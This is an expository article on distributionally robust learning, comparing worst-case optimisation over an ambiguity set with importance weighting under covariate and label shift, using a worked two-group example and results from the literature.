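# Distributionally robust learning when the test distribution is known only to lie in a set

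## Training data, test data and what may be known about the difference

Distributionally robust learning is a family of methods for training a predictive model when the data it will be used on may differ from the training data. The methods assume that the distribution of the future data lies in a stated set of distributions, and they choose the model with the best worst-case performance over that set. Importance weighting, the other main approach to this problem, makes the stronger assumption that the trainer knows how much more or less common each kind of example will become, and it weights the training losses accordingly.

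The gap between training and use is often an accident of how people collected the data. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the company took blood from university students for the healthy comparison group. A model could then separate sick from healthy almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet and other differences unrelated to the disease, but these would not help with real patients.

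### Risk, and an example with two groups

The formal setting has two probability distributions over pairs of an input x and a label y. The training distribution, P, produces the labelled examples that the learner sees. The test distribution, Q, produces the examples on which people will use the model and judge it. A loss function ℓ puts a number on how bad a prediction is, and the risk of a model f under a distribution is its expected loss there:

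R_Q(f) = E_Q[ℓ(f(x), y)]

The learner has only a finite sample from P, so it cannot compute even R_P exactly. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) estimates R_P by the equally weighted average loss on the training examples and picks the model with the lowest average, without reference to Q.

Two groups are enough to show the consequence. Group A makes up 90% of the training data, and everyone in it has outcome 0. Group B makes up the other 10%, and everyone in it has outcome 1. The model cannot see which group a person belongs to, so it predicts one number t for everybody and pays the squared difference between t and the outcome. If group B's share of the test distribution is q, then a fraction 1 − q of people cost t² each and a fraction q cost (1 − t)² each, which gives

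R(t, q) = (1 − q)t² + q(1 − t)² = q(1 − q) + (t − q)²

The first term, q(1 − q), is the variance of the outcome and does not depend on t. The second term is the excess test risk, which is the model's risk under Q minus the lowest risk under Q of any model in the class. With enough data to estimate the shares accurately, ERM picks t = 0.1. If the test share is also 0.1, the risk is 0.09 and the excess is zero. If group B's share rises to 0.3, the risk rises to 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25. Of that 0.16 increase, 0.12 arises because the test population is harder for any model in the class to predict, and the remaining 0.04 is due to the training method.

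### Kinds of shift

The density ratio of an example is its probability density under Q divided by its density under P. When group B's share goes from 0.1 under P to 0.3 under Q, the ratio is 0.3/0.1 = 3 for members of B and 0.7/0.9, about 0.78, for members of A.

The division makes sense only if the support of Q, the region where Q places probability, lies inside the support of P. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, states this condition as absolute continuity, which means that any set of examples with probability zero under P must also have probability zero under Q. Tasche calls this a rather strong assumption, and much of the literature tries to do without it. Where it fails, the ratio is infinite, and weighting cannot help because the training set contains no examples there to weight.

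The commonly named kinds of shift differ in what the density ratio may depend on. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the distribution of labels given inputs stays the same, so the ratio depends on x alone. An example is a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then used to sort cartoons of them. Under label shift, the shares of the labels change while the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same, so the ratio depends on y alone. Label shift suits cases in which the label causes the input, such as a disease that causes symptoms and whose prevalence changes. Tasche studies the case in which the ratio is a function of x times a function of y, and shows that every such shift amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift.

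Subpopulation shift changes the shares of groups but not the distribution within each group, so the ratio depends only on the group. The University of Pennsylvania's *distribution shift* lecture notes classify it as covariate shift. That is right when the inputs reveal the group, but it can be wrong when they don't, as in the two-group example. If the group were an input, the move from q = 0.1 to q = 0.3 would be a covariate shift, because the outcome given the group never changes. But the model's inputs don't include the group and are the same for everyone, so the distribution of labels given the inputs changes, with the chance of outcome 1 rising from 10% to 30%.

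Hidden variables of this sort are common in practice. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) contrasts computer vision, where human labels are consistent across image collections and covariate shift dominates, with tabular data, where missing variables and hidden confounders often change the relation between inputs and labels. A change in this relation is also hard to define at an input that P never produces, because P has no label distribution there to compare with Q's. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) avoids this problem by matching training inputs to test inputs by optimal transport and comparing the labels within each matched pair.

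### Why the learner needs some assumption

Suppose that nobody restricts Q at all. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) considers a test distribution with the same inputs as the training distribution and every label flipped, so that all cats become dogs and all dogs become cats. Call this distribution Q₂, and let Q₁ be identical to P. The learner's training data are the same in both cases, and so are any unlabelled test inputs it might gather, so it has no ground for returning different models. But whenever a model f is right under Q₁ it is wrong under Q₂, and therefore

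error of f under Q₁ + error of f under Q₂ = 1

The larger of the two errors is at least 1/2, which a coin toss would also achieve. More training data cannot change this, since the data would be the same in both cases. In the two-group example, the two cases are q = 0 and q = 1. Their risks are t² and (1 − t)², and the larger is at least 0.25 for every t.

A modest assumption such as covariate shift rules out flipped labels only where P has support. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out the corresponding impossibility result for mismatched supports. Two test problems can agree everywhere on the support of P and differ outside it, and no learner with training data alone can guarantee low error on both. If a share α of the test inputs falls outside the support of P, the same sum as before shows that the learner's two errors on that region add up to α, so the larger is at least α/2.

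In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) also gave the learner unlabelled test inputs. They examined the assumptions that the input distributions are similar, that some model in the class has low error under both P and Q, and that the shift is a covariate shift. Without test labels, no algorithm can guarantee low test error from covariate shift and only one of the other two assumptions. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), the error can then exceed 1/2 with probability above 1/2, and covariate shift is redundant once the other two assumptions hold. Covariate shift is a weak assumption because it constrains the labels one input at a time. A finite training set contains few of the possible inputs, and knowing that the labels of the others have not changed is of little use to a learner that never knew those labels.

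Knowing both P and the distribution of test inputs exactly is still not enough to determine Q. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, considered the seemingly easier task of estimating a given classifier's accuracy under Q. They proved that, with no restriction on the classifier, this is possible exactly when the assumptions about the shift determine a single distribution of labels given inputs. In one of their examples, two bell curves are consistent with both a covariate shift and a label shift. The same ambiguity arises in a discrete example. Suppose half the training patients are ill, and a symptom appears in 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy, so that half of all patients show it. Among test patients, 60% show it. If this is a covariate shift, 56% of the test patients are ill. If it is a label shift, two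 thirds are. A rule that treats everyone as ill is therefore wrong in either 44% or 33% of cases, and no amount of unlabelled data can determine which.

### What the learner may know, from most to least

The possible states of knowledge run from complete to empty.

| What the learner knows about Q | In the two-group example | What the learner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Q equals P | q = 0.1 | Use ERM, which estimates the right risk |
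| The density ratio | q = 0.3, so B's ratio is 3 and A's is 0.78 | Weight each training loss by the ratio |
| Unlabelled test inputs | Test cases arrive without group or outcome | Learn about the inputs of Q, and here nothing about q |
| Q lies in a stated set | q is between 0.1 and 0.3 | Minimise the highest risk over the set |
| Nothing | q is anywhere from 0 to 1 | Guard against every possible q |

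Unlabelled test inputs are useful only with an assumption about how the test distribution differs from the training distribution. Under covariate shift they give an estimate of the density ratio, and under label shift they do so less directly. Without either assumption they leave the labels undetermined, as the example of the patients with the symptom showed. Tasche notes that even if the shift is assumed to be a product of the two kinds, the test inputs alone do not single out one such shift unless the trainer adds further constraints.

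In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner proved that unlabelled test inputs reduce the number of labelled examples a learner needs in some settings. They also proved that, even under very strong assumptions, the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In testable learning with distribution shift, a more recent line of work described in *From Approximation to Emergence*, the learner may look at the unlabelled test inputs and refuse to return a model, provided that every model it does return has low risk.

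Distributionally robust learning addresses the case in the fourth row. The distributions that the learner treats as possible test distributions form the ambiguity set. *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information* (Sutter, Krause and Kuhn, 2021) gives the example of a heart-disease study with too many elderly men. The researchers cannot sample the general population, but they may know that its average age is between 40 and 45, which makes every distribution with an average age in that range a candidate for Q. Sutter and colleagues also assume that Q is the candidate closest to P, a much stronger assumption than that Q is in the set. They call the learning problem "hopeless" in general when the shift is arbitrary and unknown.

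The ranking is rough, since a narrow set can give the learner more information than a large sample of unlabelled inputs. The ambiguity set is the most general of the five descriptions because it covers the first two rows when it contains a single distribution and the last row when it contains every distribution.

### The distributionally robust objective

Write F for the class of models and U for the ambiguity set. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) solves

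min over f in F of [ max over Q in U of R_Q(f) ]

The inner maximum is the worst-case risk of f, which is its highest risk under any distribution in U. The outer minimum picks the model with the lowest worst-case risk. If the true test distribution lies in U, the chosen model's risk cannot exceed this value. Many versions define U as all distributions within a given distance, called the radius, of a central one. The central distribution is usually the empirical distribution, which puts equal weight on each training example. *DRO* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library with 14 formulations, most of which differ in how they measure the distance.

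The rule behind the formula comes from Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions between 1939 and 1950. He proposed ranking decisions by their worst outcome and choosing the one whose worst outcome is least bad. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces how this rule entered optimisation. In 1973 Soyster replaced the probability distribution of an uncertain quantity with a set of values and optimised against the worst value in it, an approach that became robust optimisation. It treats every value in the set alike, however improbable, so it can be very cautious. Scarf had already found a middle way in 1958, when he asked how much stock a newsvendor should order if only the mean and variance of demand are known. He took the worst case over all demand distributions with that mean and variance. Delage and Ye named this approach distributionally robust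 optimisation in 2010.

Kuhn and colleagues also cite a justification from economics for considering the worst case. Many people prefer a bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls to a bet on an urn with an unknown mixture. Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 theory explains this preference by supposing that people judge an option by its lowest expected utility over a set of distributions. This explains why someone might want to use the worst case, but having a set of distributions does not require it. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2022), in *Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, mention Hurwicz's alternative, a weighted average of the worst and best cases. The resulting problems are typically non-convex and so harder to solve.

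How cautious DRO is depends on U. Rahimian and Mehrotra place DRO between two extremes. If U contains only the true distribution, the problem is ordinary optimisation of an expected value, and if U contains every distribution on the support, it is robust optimisation. In the two-group example, the set {q = 0.1} again gives t = 0.1. Allowing any q from 0 to 1 gives t = 0.5, where the risk is 0.25 for every q. That risk is 0.16 higher than ERM's if the shares don't change, equal to ERM's at q = 0.3, and lower only if group B's share rises above 0.3.

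## Importance weighting when the density ratio is known or estimated

A learner that knows group B's share will be 0.3 does not need to consider the worst case. It can estimate the risk under Q from training examples drawn from P by weighting some of them more than others. Shimodaira proposed this for covariate shift in 2000. The name importance weighting comes from importance sampling, an older technique for estimating an average under one distribution using draws from another.

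### The weighted risk

Write z for an example (x, y), P(z) and Q(z) for its densities, and w(z) = Q(z)/P(z) for the density ratio. Multiplying and dividing by P(z) gives

R_Q(f) = Σ Q(z) ℓ(f, z) = Σ P(z) · [Q(z)/P(z)] · ℓ(f, z) = E_P[w(z) ℓ(f, z)]

with integrals in place of sums when the data are continuous. The risk under Q is therefore the average weighted loss under P, for any model and any loss. Given n training examples, the learner minimises (1/n) Σ w(zᵢ) ℓ(f, zᵢ).

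The identity requires the support of Q to lie inside that of P. If a share α of the test distribution Q lies outside the support of P, the weights average 1 − α under P instead of 1, and the weighted risk omits the losses on that share. The ratio must also be correct, since any other weights give the risk under some other distribution.

In the two-group example with q = 0.3, where the ratios are 3 for B and 7/9 for A, the weighted risk of a prediction t is

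0.9 × (7/9) × t² + 0.1 × 3 × (1 − t)² = 0.7t² + 0.3(1 − t)²

which is the risk under Q. Its minimum is at t = 0.3, where the risk is 0.21, so weighting removes the whole of ERM's excess of 0.04.

People sometimes know the density ratio because they designed the sample. If selection depends only on x, the weight is the overall probability of selection divided by the probability of selection given x (Kimura and Hino, 2024, *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*). A survey that deliberately undersamples one region can use this weight to correct for the imbalance exactly.

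The same correction applies to choosing between models. Ordinary cross-validation, which holds out part of the training data and measures the loss there, estimates the risk under P. Weighting the held-out losses gives a nearly unbiased estimate of the risk under Q. Kimura and Hino also mention 2016 experiments by Kouw and Loog in which various weighted estimates were consistently below the true risk. A plausible reason is that the weights are uneven, and most small samples miss the rare examples with the largest weights.

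### What the weights cost

Weighting makes the risk estimate right on average but noisier, because a few examples contribute much of the total. The usual measure of this cost is the mean squared weight under P. In the example it is

E_P[w²] = 0.9 × (7/9)² + 0.1 × 3² = 1.44

If every example's loss had the same variance, a weighted average of n losses would be as noisy as an unweighted average of n / E_P[w²] losses. The effective sample size of 100 weighted examples is then about 69.

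That figure is only a guide, because losses are usually related to weights. In the example, members of B have both the largest weight and the largest error at t = 0.3. For large n, the weighted estimate of t has a variance of about 0.49/n, compared with 0.21/n for an estimate from n labelled examples from Q. So 100 training examples estimate t about as precisely as 43 test examples.

Weighting is still the better choice here. The excess test risk is the squared error in t. With 100 examples, its expected value is about 0.005 with weights and 0.041 without. ERM would have lower expected risk only with fewer than about ten examples. If B's share rose only to 0.15, ERM would be better up to about 36 examples, because its bias would be smaller and the weights would still add noise.

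Weighting can greatly reduce the effective sample size when inputs are high-dimensional. Suppose an input is normally distributed with variance 1, and its mean shifts by one standard deviation between training and test. The mean squared weight is then e, about 2.7. If ten independent inputs all shift this way, the mean squared weight is e¹⁰, and about 22,000 training examples give an effective sample size of one.

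Several methods accept some bias in exchange for less noise. Kimura and Hino describe one from Shimodaira, which raises each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. Setting λ = 1/2 in the example changes the weights to 1.73 and 0.88. One hundred examples then count as 93, but the learner picks t = 0.18 and has a risk of 0.225. Yamada and colleagues instead divide the test density by a mixture of the two densities, (1 − λ)P + λQ, so no weight can exceed 1/λ.

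### Learning bounds and minimax rates for a known ratio

The mean squared weight also limits how far the weighted average can stray from the true risk. Take one fixed model, a loss between 0 and 1, and weights no larger than M. The variance of the weighted loss is at most E_P[w²]. Bernstein's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent quantities, then says that with probability at least 1 − δ

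R_Q(f) ≤ weighted average + √(2 E_P[w²] log(1/δ) / n) + 2M log(1/δ) / (3n)

For a class of N models, replacing δ by δ/N makes the inequality hold for all of them at once. In *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010) proved upper and lower bounds for bounded weights. They also gave guarantees for unbounded weights if the mean squared weight is finite, and related this condition to the Rényi divergence, another measure of difference between distributions. They also identified simple cases in which weighting fails.

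The condition allows some unbounded ratios and excludes others. If the inputs are normal with variance 0.9 in training and 1 at test, the ratio grows without limit in the tails, but its mean square is finite. If the test variance is at least twice the training variance, the mean square is infinite.

An upper bound on the error of weighting doesn't show whether another method could do better. Minimax theory addresses this by deriving how fast the error of the best possible method shrinks as the sample grows, in the worst case over a family of problems. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, derived such rates for regression under covariate shift. They studied kernel ridge regression, which fits a flexible function by minimising the squared error plus a penalty on roughness. They assumed that the true regression function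 (the average label at each input) belongs to the class of functions the method fits.

Suppose first that the ratio never exceeds M, that the class has D free coefficients, and that the labels have noise variance σ². Every method then has an error under Q of at least a constant times σ²MD/n on some problem in this family. Unweighted kernel ridge regression attains this rate up to a logarithmic factor. In richer classes, the best penalty shrinks as M grows, so choosing it requires knowing M but nothing else about the ratio.

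The form of the regularisation matters more under covariate shift than without it. Ma and colleagues also considered unweighted ERM constrained to functions no rougher than the true one. When P = Q, this works as well as using a penalty. Under covariate shift, they found a sequence of problems, with M growing as n^(2/3), on which the constrained estimator's worst-case error never falls below a fixed constant, while the error of kernel ridge regression falls as n^(−2/9). The constrained estimator finds the best fit where P has data, but may fit poorly where Q has data. The constraint excludes the best penalised estimates, which are considerably rougher than the true function.

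When only the mean squared weight is bounded, by V², Ma and colleagues use weights but truncate them at √(nV²). The error under Q is then of order σ²V²D/n, up to logarithmic factors, and no method can improve on this by more than such factors. They compare this with the rate √(V²D/n) that follows from the bounds of Cortes and colleagues. If V²D = 100 and n = 10,000, the two rates give errors of 0.01 and 0.1 respectively, ignoring constants, noise variance and logarithms.

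*Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift* (2023) extends these results to other losses, including the check loss used to predict quantiles. Unweighted learning is again optimal when the ratio is bounded, but in the worst case it is far from optimal when only the ratio's mean square is bounded. *Spectral Algorithms under Covariate Shift* (2025) treats a wider family of regularisation methods that includes kernel ridge regression, and shows that truncated weights achieve rates arbitrarily close to optimal for this family.

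For label shift (also called target shift) with known weights, *Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Target Shift* (2022) also establishes minimax rates. Bounded weights lead to the same rate under label shift and covariate shift, but heavy-tailed weights are more harmful under covariate shift, where they interact with the geometry of the inputs.

### When weighting is unnecessary

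An unweighted method can be optimal for a distribution it does not use. In the two-group example, this happens when the model can use group membership as an input. The model can then predict 0 for members of A and 1 for members of B, which gives zero risk for every value of q. ERM finds these predictions once the training set contains a member of each group, so weighting cannot improve on them. If the model must make one prediction for everybody, the best prediction depends on the group shares and the weights matter.

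Under covariate shift, the true relation between inputs and labels is the same for P and Q. If the model class is well specified, meaning that it contains this relation, then for squared loss a single model is best under both. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi, 2024) concludes that ERM on the training data then converges to the model with the lowest test risk, given enough overlap between the distributions. If the class is misspecified, every model in it is wrong on some inputs. ERM puts the errors where P has little data, and these may be the inputs that are common under Q.

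Kato and colleagues compared fitting with and without estimated weights in simulations with 1,000 labelled training examples and 500 test inputs. The true relation was quadratic in two inputs. When they fitted a linear model, the mean squared error was 7.30 without weights and 3.82 with them. When they fitted the correct quadratic form, the errors were 1.01 and 1.02, close to the noise variance of 1. In a second simulation, the model was again misspecified, but weighting did not help. They fitted a linear model to binary outcomes from a logistic curve, and the error was 0.194 without weights and 0.195 with them.

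A more flexible model may therefore help more than weighting. In the quadratic simulation, unweighted kernel ridge regression reached 1.03 without being given the true form. But a flexible model class can still be misspecified, and Kimura and Hino cite work by Gogolashvili and colleagues showing that weighting is still necessary for misspecified non-parametric models. With large neural networks, there is a separate problem: the effect of importance weights can fade once the network fits all its training data.

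Even when the class is well specified, the ratio must not be too extreme. If the ratio is at most M, then a model's mean squared distance from the true function under Q is at most M times its distance under P, so learning well on P is enough. Xu, Yu and Huang (2025), in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios*, extended this argument to unbounded ratios with light tails. If very large ratios are exponentially rare in the training data, the learner can concentrate on the region where the ratio is below a multiple of log n, because the rest adds almost nothing to the error. In their simulations, the unweighted estimator could beat the weighted one even when the weights used the true ratio. Unweighted learning can still be far from optimal when only the ratio's mean square is bounded, because a finite mean square allows much heavier tails.

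### Estimating the ratio from unlabelled inputs

Except in designed samples, the learner usually has to estimate the ratio. Under covariate shift, it can do so from inputs drawn from P and Q, without test labels. Most methods fit a function ŵ directly to the ratio, because dividing one estimated density by another magnifies the errors wherever the training density is close to zero.

Kernel mean matching, introduced by Huang and colleagues in 2006, weights the training inputs so that their averages of kernel functions match those of the test inputs. It uses kernel functions because many different weightings would equalise the plain averages of the inputs. With a Gaussian kernel, this amounts to matching all the moments of the two distributions.

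The Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) treats ŵ times the training density as an estimate of the test density. It minimises the KL divergence from Q to this estimate. Only one term of the divergence depends on ŵ, so the task reduces to

maximise E_Q[log ŵ(x)] subject to E_P[ŵ(x)] = 1

The learner can replace both expectations by averages over its two samples.

Least-squares importance fitting minimises the mean squared error of ŵ under P. This seems to require the unknown ratio, but expanding the square and applying the weighting identity gives

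E_P[(ŵ − w)²] = E_P[ŵ²] − 2E_Q[ŵ] + a constant

Kato and colleagues use the unconstrained version of the method because it only requires solving a set of linear equations. If the inputs reveal the group, ŵ can take one value per group. For group B, the method minimises 0.1ŵ² − 0.6ŵ, which gives ŵ = 3, the test share divided by the training share. If the inputs don't reveal the group, the unlabelled inputs have the same distribution under P and Q, and all these methods return a ratio of 1.

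All of these methods work poorly when the two distributions are far apart. Telescoping estimation, which Kimura and Hino attribute to Rhodes and colleagues, builds a chain of intermediate distributions between P and Q, estimates the ratio between each neighbouring pair, and multiplies the results.

Theory for estimated ratios long assumed that the true ratio has an upper limit. Xu and colleagues proved nearly optimal rates without it for neural-network estimators that use either the least-squares criterion or logistic regression, which obtains the ratio by learning to tell test inputs from training inputs. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, instead start from Yamada's mixture. They estimate the relative ratio

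φ = w / (λw + 1 − λ)

which never exceeds 1/λ, truncate the estimate, and convert it back to an estimate of w. The truncation is needed because the conversion is very sensitive near the limit. With λ = 1/2, a relative ratio of 1.98 corresponds to w = 99, and one of 1.97 corresponds to w = 66.

Liu and colleagues then used the estimated weights for regression and obtained near-optimal rates, provided the number of unlabelled inputs grows as a power of the number of labelled examples. A higher power extends the result to target functions with a wider range of smoothness. Collecting enough unlabelled data is feasible for web text but less so for patients in a small hospital.

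Label shift calls for a different calculation, because the ratio depends on labels that the learner doesn't see at test time. When there are only a few possible labels, black box shift estimation obtains the weights from the predictions of any reasonable classifier. In the earlier example of a symptom that 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy show, let the classifier call everyone with the symptom ill. The weights for ill and healthy patients must then satisfy

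0.4 w_ill + 0.1 w_healthy = 0.6
0.1 w_ill + 0.4 w_healthy = 0.4

where the coefficients on the left are the shares of training patients with each combination of prediction and true label, and the right-hand sides are the shares of each prediction at test. The solution is w_ill = 4/3 and w_healthy = 2/3, which agrees with the earlier figure of two thirds ill. If the symptom were equally common in both groups, the two equations would no longer determine the weights. According to the error bound that Kimura and Hino report, the estimate also becomes less reliable as the classifier approaches this case.

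When the label is continuous, these two equations become an integral equation whose unknown is a function, and small errors in the data can cause large errors in the solution. Liu and Guo (2026), in *Learning under Target Shift*, solved a regularised version using labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs. The error of their estimated ratio shrinks as n^(−s/(2s + 2)), where s measures the ratio's smoothness. At s = 1 this is n^(−1/4), so halving the error takes 16 times as much data. Regression with the estimated weights attains the optimal rate of ordinary kernel regression if enough data are used to estimate the ratio. Otherwise, the error in the ratio determines the rate.

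### How a wrong ratio reaches the predictor

Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks Under Covariate Shift*, split the error of a weighted risk estimate into two parts. One is the usual sampling error, which shrinks as labelled examples accumulate. The other is a bias due to the wrong ratio:

R_Q(f) − E_P[ŵ ℓ] = E_P[(w − ŵ) ℓ]

If the loss never exceeds C, this bias is at most C times the average absolute error of ŵ under P. More labelled examples reduce the bias only if they also improve ŵ.

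Suppose the learner in the two-group example believes that q will be 0.5, but it will actually be 0.3. The learner gives members of B a weight of 5 and members of A a weight of 0.56, and it picks t = 0.5. The true risk is 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25, the same as ERM's, and weighting also makes the estimate noisier. With the wrong weights, the risk of t = 0.3 appears to be 0.29 instead of 0.21, so the learner rejects the best prediction. In general, if the learner believes q will be r, the excess test risk is (r − 0.3)², so weighting beats ERM only when r is between 0.1 and 0.5.

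Under covariate shift with a well-specified class, the true function minimises the weighted squared error for any positive weights, so wrong weights make the estimate noisier without changing what it converges to. *Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Target Shift* shows that under label shift, however, wrong weights leave a bias that no amount of training data removes, because they change the relation between inputs and labels that the learner estimates.

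The bias can be large because ratios are hard to estimate. Kato and colleagues cite a convergence rate for kernel estimators between n^(−1/2) and n^(−1/4), where n is the size of the smaller of the two samples. Errors in a model with a fixed number of parameters normally shrink as n^(−1/2), so the error from the ratio can exceed the model's own error. A learner can guard against all the ratios in a set around its estimate, which is a form of DRO, or it can try to cancel part of the error.

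### Doubly robust correction

The method of Kato and colleagues cancels part of the error with a second estimate. Besides ŵ, the learner fits a pilot regression g, which predicts the average label at each input and may be more flexible than the model it finally wants to use. For squared loss, it then estimates the risk of a model f by

average over test inputs of (g(x) − f(x))²
+ average over training examples of ŵ(x) · [(y − f(x))² − (g(x) − f(x))²]

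The first line uses the pilot's predictions in place of the missing test labels, and the second corrects those predictions using the real labels.

If g is the true regression function, the bracket averages to the noise variance at each input. This doesn't depend on f, so errors in ŵ cannot affect which model comes out best. If ŵ is the true ratio, the weighted average of (g − f)² over the training data cancels the first line in expectation, leaving the correctly weighted loss. The estimator is doubly robust, meaning that only one of g and ŵ needs to converge to the truth. Kato and colleagues fit g and ŵ on one half of the data, compute the risk on the other half, then swap the halves, so that errors in the fits are independent of the examples used to compute the risk.

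When both ingredients are slightly wrong, their errors multiply. Lee and Ma (2025), in *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation*, proved a bound for finite samples in which the two estimates contribute

4 × (error of ŵ) × (error of g)

to the excess test risk, with both errors measured as root mean squares under P. The other terms depend on the sample sizes and the richness of the model class. Two errors that each shrink as n^(−1/4) therefore contribute a term that shrinks as n^(−1/2). Lee and Ma assume that both estimates are bounded and that the class contains the true regression function.

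This last assumption limits the result's practical value, since ERM often needs no correction when the class is well specified. Kato and colleagues also assume it in their main theorem on the estimator's large-sample distribution. Their evidence for the misspecified case comes partly from simulation. When they fitted a linear model to the quadratic relation, the doubly robust error was 3.09, against 3.82 for ordinary weighting. With the correct form it was 1.08, slightly worse than the 1.01 of plain ERM, a difference they attribute to splitting the data. They say most of the gain under misspecification comes from the flexible pilot. A flexible regression on its own had an error of 1.03, so the correction is of interest mainly when the final model has to be simple, for instance because people must be able to read its coefficients.

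Double robustness also requires the relation between inputs and labels to be the same under P and Q. When the group is not among the model's inputs, a pilot fitted to the training data predicts 0.1 for everyone, and a ratio estimated from the inputs equals 1. If B's share of the test population is 0.3, both are wrong, and the doubly robust estimate is t = 0.1, the same as ERM's. Enabe and Provasi found a related failure on real data. Their upper bound on the test risk assumes covariate shift, and in the one recorded case where the bound failed, the label distribution had also changed.

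## What is guaranteed when the test distribution lies in the set

Importance weighting requires the density ratio to estimate the risk under Q. If we know only that Q belongs to an ambiguity set U, we cannot estimate this risk, but we can bound it from above.

### The guarantee and its proof

Write V(f) for the worst-case risk of a model f. If Q is in U, the risk under Q is one of the numbers of which V(f) is the maximum, so

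R_Q(f) ≤ V(f)

The proof does not depend on the form of the set, the loss or the training method, so it covers a model trained by ERM as well as one trained by DRO. DRO minimises V(f), so no other model in the class has a smaller upper bound on expected loss that holds for the whole set. Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, state the guarantee for a newsvendor who orders stock before seeing the demand. For every distribution in the set, the expected profit from the DRO order is at least the optimal value of the DRO problem.

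In the two-group example, suppose the trainer knows that group B's share of the test population will lie between 0.05 and 0.3. The risk of a prediction t can be rewritten as

R(t, q) = t² + (1 − 2t)q

When t is below 1/2, the risk rises with q, so the worst case is q = 0.3, where the risk is 0.21 + (t − 0.3)². When t is 1/2 or more, the worst-case risk is at least 0.25. DRO therefore predicts t = 0.3, which guarantees a risk of at most 0.21. ERM's prediction of 0.1 guarantees only a risk of at most 0.25.

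If B's share is 0.5, DRO's risk is 0.29 and the guarantee fails. The trainer could not have foreseen this from the training data, which contain no information about q. Membership in the set is sufficient but not necessary for the risk to stay within the guaranteed bound. A share of 0.02 is also outside the set, yet DRO's risk is only 0.098.

### When the set is built from a sample

Many ambiguity sets are defined relative to P, which the trainer knows only through a sample. Suppose the trainer knows that B's share at test will be between half and three times its share under P. The true range is again 0.05 to 0.3. But if a sample of 100 contains seven members of B, the trainer will compute a range of 0.035 to 0.21, pick t = 0.21 and report a limit of 0.166 on the risk. At a test share of 0.3, the actual risk is 0.218. The top of the computed range falls below 0.3 in about 45% of samples of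 this size.

A similar problem affects ERM even without distribution shift. Rahimian and Mehrotra show that the lowest average loss on a training sample underestimates, on average, the risk of the model that achieves it. In the two-group example, with 100 examples and Q equal to P, the lowest training loss averages 0.0891, while the risk of the chosen prediction averages 0.0909. A guarantee computed from a sample therefore needs a margin for sampling error and can hold only with a stated probability.

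One way to add the margin is to enlarge the set. For a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, if Q is within r of P and the empirical distribution is within s of P, then Q is within r + s of the empirical distribution. DRO with radius r + s around the empirical distribution therefore has the guarantee whenever the empirical distribution is within s of P. In the sample with seven members of B, a 95% upper confidence limit for B's share under P is about 0.13. The enlarged range reaches 0.39, and DRO guarantees a risk of at most about 0.24. For robust methods in least-squares regression, Nietert and Kuhn (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, enlarge the radius by √(v/(nδ)), where v measures how variable the data are and δ is the permitted probability of failure. They require a sample large enough that this increase at most doubles the radius.

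It is also possible to keep the radius and add an error term to the risk. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, compared the lowest worst-case risk for a set around P with the value computed for a set of the same radius around the sample. With probability at least 1 − exp(−2nε²/β²), the first exceeds the second by less than

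2Dₙ + ε

where β is an upper limit on the loss and Dₙ measures the richness of the model class. Under suitable conditions Dₙ goes to zero as the sample grows. For a loss between 0 and 1, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, ε is 0.012. Birrell and Shen also proved that the model trained on the sample is close to optimal for the set around P.

The KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so it needs another argument. Sutter and colleagues, who take Q to be the closest distribution to P that fits the known facts, need a radius r that covers only the sampling error. If the data can take K different values, the test risk exceeds the value that DRO reports with probability at most

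e^(−rn) (n + 1)^K

With two possible values and 1,000 examples, a radius of 0.02 keeps this probability to about 0.2%. At a radius of 0.01, the formula gives a number above 1, so it provides no guarantee. Sutter and colleagues proved that, in large samples, DRO is the least conservative of the methods whose failure probability shrinks at this rate.

### Lower risk than ERM and low excess risk

People who recommend DRO may be claiming that its test risk has a known upper limit, that this risk is lower than ERM's, or that it is close to the lowest in the model class. Only the first claim follows from Q being in U. The two-group example is a counterexample to the other two.

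| Method | Prediction t | Risk at q = 0.05 | Risk at q = 0.15 | Risk at q = 0.3 | Risk at q = 0.5 (outside the set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting with the true ratio | q | 0.0475 | 0.1275 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| ERM | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| DRO over 0.05 to 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

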